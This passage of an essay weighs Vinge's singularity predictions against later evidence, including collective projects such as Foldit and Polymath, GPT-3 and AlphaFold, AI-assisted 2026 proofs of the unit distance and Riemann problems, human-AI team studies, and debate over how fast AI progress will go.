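Bainbridge's proposal to study people in these worlds had more lasting results, but findings from one game did not always apply elsewhere. Müller, Ghawi and Pfeffer (2023), in *Reviewing the potentials of MMOGs as research environments*, describe several findings about friendship and trade that held both in online games and outside them. One team found that players' guilds in World of Warcraft form in a similar way to street gangs, but an adapted version of their model did not work when other researchers tried it in EverQuest 2. In 2005 an infectious spell escaped its makers' control in World of Warcraft, and epidemiologists hoped to learn from how players behaved. But a player who catches a virtual plague loses some status and comes back to life, so players' reactions are a doubtful guide to how people would act in a real plague.

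Second Life was losing its appeal by about 2010. Sendra-Portero, Lorenzo-Álvarez and colleagues (2024), in *The Second Life Metaverse and Its Usefulness in Medical Education*, list three likely reasons. It was hard to learn, it took up time that people needed for their lives outside it, and Facebook, Twitter and similar services were much easier to use. It survived in some niches. Sendra-Portero's group in Málaga has used Second Life to teach more than 4,000 people over 13 years, through seminars, team exercises and simulated examinations.

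Croquet, the example Stearns found in Vinge's commentary, had a similar history. In 2007 its developers released the software for anyone to use, and some of them started a company, Qwaq, that sold virtual meeting rooms to businesses. Qwaq was renamed Teleplace and closed a few years later. By 2020 several of the original developers were trying again with a version that ran in a web browser.

The pandemic then gave virtual worlds a rare opportunity, because almost every scientific meeting had to move online. Second Life gained users, but scientists mostly chose Zoom for video and Slack or something similar for text. A large machine learning conference planned for Ethiopia in April 2020 used recorded talks, Zoom and a chat program. Some organisers missed the chance encounters of a real meeting. Another large machine learning conference held its December poster sessions in Gather, where people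 steer small figures around a flat map and see each other on video when their figures come close. Djorgovski had been right that scientists could do without much of their travel, but he had overestimated how much they wanted to meet in virtual worlds.

### Misinformation and hijacked groups

Vinge had warned that outsiders could feed an online group false information or take it over. In a 2018 study in *Science*, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured the spread of false information on Twitter. They examined about 126,000 chains of posts from 2006 to 2017, in which about three million people had spread stories that fact-checkers had judged true or false. Users were 70 per cent more likely to repeat a false story than a true one, and true stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

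False stories still spread further and faster when the researchers removed automated accounts, so people were mainly responsible for the difference. The false stories were also more novel, which may be why people passed them on. The study covers only stories that somebody thought worth checking, so it does not measure how much of everything on Twitter was false. But it is evidence against the hope that a large, well-connected public will sort good information from bad simply by passing it around.

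Vinge's fear that groups would be hijacked also came true. In May 2016, Russian operators who ran two Facebook pages, one for Texan patriots and one for American Muslims, used them to call opposing rallies at the same Islamic centre in Houston. Real people turned up on both sides out of conviction, unaware that strangers had called the rallies for their own purpose.

Unlike Twitter and Facebook, the successful research projects had a way to test each contribution before anyone built on it. Foldit calculated a score, Galaxy Zoo collected many people's answers about the same picture, and Polymath's participants could check each step of an argument. On Twitter, a post succeeded if others repeated it, whether or not it was true.

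### Were the groups more intelligent than their members?

A fair test of a group's intelligence would compare it with its best member working alone, with the same software and a reasonable amount of time. Without that comparison, it is easy to mistake extra labour for extra intelligence. One person would need more than 12 years without sleep to make Galaxy Zoo's 40 million classifications at ten seconds each, but almost any volunteer could have made any one of them. Folding@home fails the test more clearly, because its volunteers did not need to think about proteins.

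Foldit comes closer to passing. Its players shared scripts and improved one another's models, and some of their results were better than those of both the software and the professionals. However, the 2010 test compared players with a program, so it shows that people with software can beat software alone, but not how much better the group was than its most gifted player. The evidence from Polymath has a similar gap, because nobody knows how long Gowers or Tao would have needed alone. The Polymath group's clearest advantage was that when one person got stuck, another often happened to know the right technique.

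On this evidence, a few networks had produced groups that were more capable than their members at one kind of problem, for as long as the problem lasted. These groups fit Vinge's later, looser idea of a group mind, but they fall far short of the superhuman entity in his 1993 essay because a small number of scientists still chose each problem, built the software and decided what the answers meant.

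## Did greater intelligence come from networks or from AI?

Greater intelligence came mostly from AI that had learned from networks. The two most impressive AI systems of 2020 depended on text and measurements that people had been sharing for decades. By late 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that no online group had been able to solve, and at some tasks a human partner had become a hindrance.

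### GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2

In May 2020 the company OpenAI described GPT-3, a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Given a few examples of a task, such as translation, it could often do the task correctly without further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 got all its two-digit additions right, about 80 per cent of three-digit ones and about a quarter of four-digit ones. People asked to judge whether a person or GPT-3 had written a short news article were right 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

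GPT-3 learned all this from people's writing. About 60 per cent of its training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. English Wikipedia supplied 3 per cent, and the model went through it more than three times. Another 22 per cent came from pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, provided the link had earned at least three points from other users. Those voters unknowingly helped select the Common Crawl text too, because OpenAI filtered it with software trained to recognise pages like the ones Reddit users shared.

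AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, the problem that Foldit's players had worked on. In November 2020 it won CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its typical error along a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

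Given a protein, AlphaFold searches databases for its relatives in other species. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch, since a change in one often has to compensate for a change in the other. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) found in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that accuracy dropped substantially when the search turned up fewer than about 30 relatives. One of the databases covered more than two billion sequences. The program learned how such patterns correspond to shapes by training on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of about 170,000 structures that laboratories had been filling since 1971. The archive's contributors also used common file formats, as Szalay and Gray had wanted other scientists to do.

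In his 2005 talk, Vinge listed AI and the Internet as separate paths to the singularity. He expected them to help each other, and had written in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) that advances in AI would often have uses in intelligence amplification (IA), and the reverse. But these systems were more closely connected than that, since engineers built the AI from what the network had accumulated. One can still assign both to the AI route, because a trained model runs without the people who supplied its data. Those people were also not acting as a group mind, since most of them did not know they were contributing to an AI system.

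AI does not always need such a record. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, without any human games, because the rules determine who has won. A machine that can check its own answers needs much less from people, which has become important in mathematics.

### What people did in two proofs of 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better: the number should grow no faster than *n* to the power 1 + o(1), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that some arrangements have at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

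Erdős's grid corresponds to a simple number system, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model used number systems of higher and higher dimension, chosen to contain many elements of length one in every coordinate. Adding such an element to a point in the system gives another point, and the two are exactly one unit apart when projected onto a plane. The tools for building these systems already existed, but Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, say that letting the dimension grow without limit was new.

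OpenAI (2026) had been testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). The model produced the mathematics in one attempt. Nine outside mathematicians, including Gowers of the Polymath project, then simplified and explained the argument. One of them, Will Sawin, noticed that one prime could replace the many that the model had used, and later showed that δ could be 0.014.

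The proof also relies on ideas that mathematicians had already published, some in the 1960s. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Instead, it applied known tools in a field where few people would have tried them.

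Other AI systems could reach the same idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that worked on the problem for 15 rounds without internet access, carrying partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. They arrived at the same central approach. The team resembles one of Vinge's group minds, except that none of its members is a person. However, the researchers ran the experiment after OpenAI's announcement, so they already knew that the conjecture was false.

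A person played a larger part in proving the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says roughly that the prime numbers never stray far from their expected distribution. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with its AI system, Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, software that checks every logical step. The organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed it by the next day, according to *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026).

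Alpöge had been combining two ideas in a simplified "toy setting", and he steered the work towards a similar situation in the real problem. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, notes that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. Consistent with this, Anthropic says that Claude had failed when asked to resolve the hypothesis in an earlier attempt, though it produced a lesser result by extending mathematicians' ideas. But a better model may also have contributed to the later success.

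Of Vinge's routes, this most resembles IA, with one expert using a very powerful tool, but the expert did not end up understanding everything the tool had done. Nobody has read the whole proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### Do human partners still help?

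Vinge suggested in 1993 that some chess tournaments should admit teams of a person and a computer. Programs could already beat almost everyone, and he wanted to see how people could use them to play even better. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each man used a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary fast games a month earlier. The computers caught tactical errors for both men, which removed one of Kasparov's main advantages.

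In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, attributed their win to their skill at directing the machines, and concluded that a good process could matter more than a strong player or a strong computer.

Human-machine teams eventually lost their advantage in chess, though no single match marks when the human partner stopped helping. Kelly (2016) reports in *The Inevitable* that in a 2014 tournament such teams won 53 games and engines alone won 42. Engines have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days, leading players now draw almost every game.

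The pattern extends beyond chess. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that had each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The table gives the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A *g* of 0.64 means that the average team did better than about 74 per cent of people working alone.

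| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments, 370 comparisons | 420 papers, 1,955 comparisons |
| AI studied | mostly not generative | generative |
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better partner alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 comparisons) |

AI therefore helped people, but on average it would have been better to let the stronger partner work alone. In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. The team beat both partners when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, while together they reached 90. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 and the team 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that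 people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the machine. If so, a human partner becomes less useful as AI improves, as happened in chess.

The experiments do not show that teamwork has to fail. In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. In the 2026 analysis, studies that divided the work had better results, though other differences between the studies could explain that. AI agents did most of the 2026 review, and the human checks were small.

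Most of these experiments involve a person and an assistant, but Vinge was also interested in large groups. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that mixed groups of people and machines can do better than groups of only one or the other. In one kind of search task, people explored widely, while AI models left alone settled on a single strategy in 99 per cent of rounds. In another experiment, researchers placed three AI agents in the first generation of a chain of players. The agents passed on a strategy that only one person in 600 had found alone, and people kept using it for four generations after the machines had gone.

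But assistance from the same AI can make a group's ideas more alike. When people invented a toy from a brick and a fan, 94 per cent of the ideas they developed with ChatGPT shared overlapping concepts, and nine participants independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The group had fewer different ideas to choose from, even though each person's idea may have been better. Vinge's hope for large numbers of advisers depends partly on those advisers thinking differently from one another.

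### People, software and a proof checker

The Equational Theories Project is a more encouraging case for networks. Terence Tao proposed it on his blog in 2024. Participants studied simple algebraic laws, such as the rule that *x* combined with *y* gives the same result as *y* combined with *x*, and asked which laws imply which others. With 4,694 laws, there are 22,028,942 such questions. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that the group answered all of them.

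Software settled most of the questions in bulk, and people worked on the rest. The software was mainly conventional theorem provers, which search for proofs by fixed logical rules, rather than language models. Because Lean checked every answer, strangers could take part without anyone having to judge their competence or honesty before building on their proofs. Polymath's participants had needed to read and assess one another's arguments, which is hard to do with millions of arguments. Lean also removes much of the danger that Vinge saw in open groups, since a saboteur cannot slip in a false proof, but it does not help people decide which questions are worth asking.

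### AI's effect on shared knowledge

Sites that supplied AI with its training material have begun to lose contributors to it. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, with Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 per cent relative to these sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, so the loss was not limited to easy questions.

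In 1993 Vinge's best evidence for a group mind was people answering technical questions on Usenet, whose closest successor was Stack Overflow. A programmer who asks ChatGPT may get a faster answer, but leaves no public answer for other people to find or later models to learn from. Some communities have suffered less than others. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found little decline in programming groups on Reddit, and suggested that stronger social ties kept people there.

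Research archives have the opposite problem. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, limited each person to two submissions a month. Its statement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), says that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". In October the total rose to 42,152. The cap limits the load on moderators, but it applies equally to a careful researcher with three good papers and to someone who generates papers by the dozen.

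### Vinge's own signs

In 1993 Vinge named some signs that would show whether the singularity was approaching. He expected automation to replace increasingly high-level jobs until "true technological unemployment" arrived, ideas to spread ever faster, and radical ideas to become commonplace.

AI can now do work that only highly trained people could do before, and mathematics is the clearest example. This has not caused unemployment on the scale Vinge described, although some economists have found fewer jobs for young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. Ideas do move faster in some fields. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof covers less than six weeks, from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026 to 16 November. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035.

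In 2005 Vinge suggested that the singularity could fail to happen because of a law under which software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Large software projects would fail, and demand for hardware would fall behind Moore's law. In 2007 he developed this into a scenario he called the "Age of Failed Dreams", in which companies abandon ruined projects and chip makers slow down because nobody can make proper use of faster machines. The scenario has ageing enthusiasts wandering around old people's homes by 2040, asking where the singularity is.

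His law was partly right about diminishing returns. In the GPT-3 paper, ten times as much computing reduced the standard measure of prediction error by only about 10 per cent. But modest improvements in prediction could bring large changes in ability. The second-largest version of GPT-3 got fewer than 10 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the largest got about 80 per cent. Buyers therefore spent much more on AI chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, sold about $15 billion of data-centre products in the year to January 2023 and $115 billion in the year to January 2025.

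In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The crash closely resembled the failures of large automated systems that Vinge had in mind, but it did not reduce demand for computers. The evidence on hardware is strongly against his failure scenario. This does not show that a singularity is coming, because demand could still fall if AI disappoints its buyers.

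"Edelson's Law", which Vinge quoted in the 2007 talk, has aged especially well. It holds that the number of important insights people are failing to make grows exponentially. Vinge blamed the speed of progress and people's inability to keep up. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody can explain is a good example. McBurnett reports that Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting it.

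### What will set the pace?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect how fast people and organisations change to matter more than how fast AI improves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep growing quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a machine can verify and open-ended ones. A hospital that adopts a better diagnostic system still has to retrain staff, decide who is liable for mistakes and find out whether patients do better.

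The mathematical results partly fit this view. Lean let people confirm the Riemann proof in a day, but understanding it will take much longer. Even the check depended on years of work by the volunteers who built Lean's library of mathematics.

The best argument against Kapoor and his co-authors concerns AI research itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, argues in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything one can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". An AI company can measure whether a new training method gives a better score and adopt it without waiting for hospitals, courts or schools. If such improvements lead to further improvements, the slow adoption of AI elsewhere would not slow its development.

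Yudkowsky's argument depends on AI research having mostly measurable goals. Some of its goals are measurable, such as making a program run faster on the same chips. It is harder to test whether a research direction is a good choice or whether a high score reflects a useful ability. Max More's 1998 objection also still has some force, since large training runs take time and factories have to make the chips. Kapoor and his co-authors also take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of that research a machine can check for itself.
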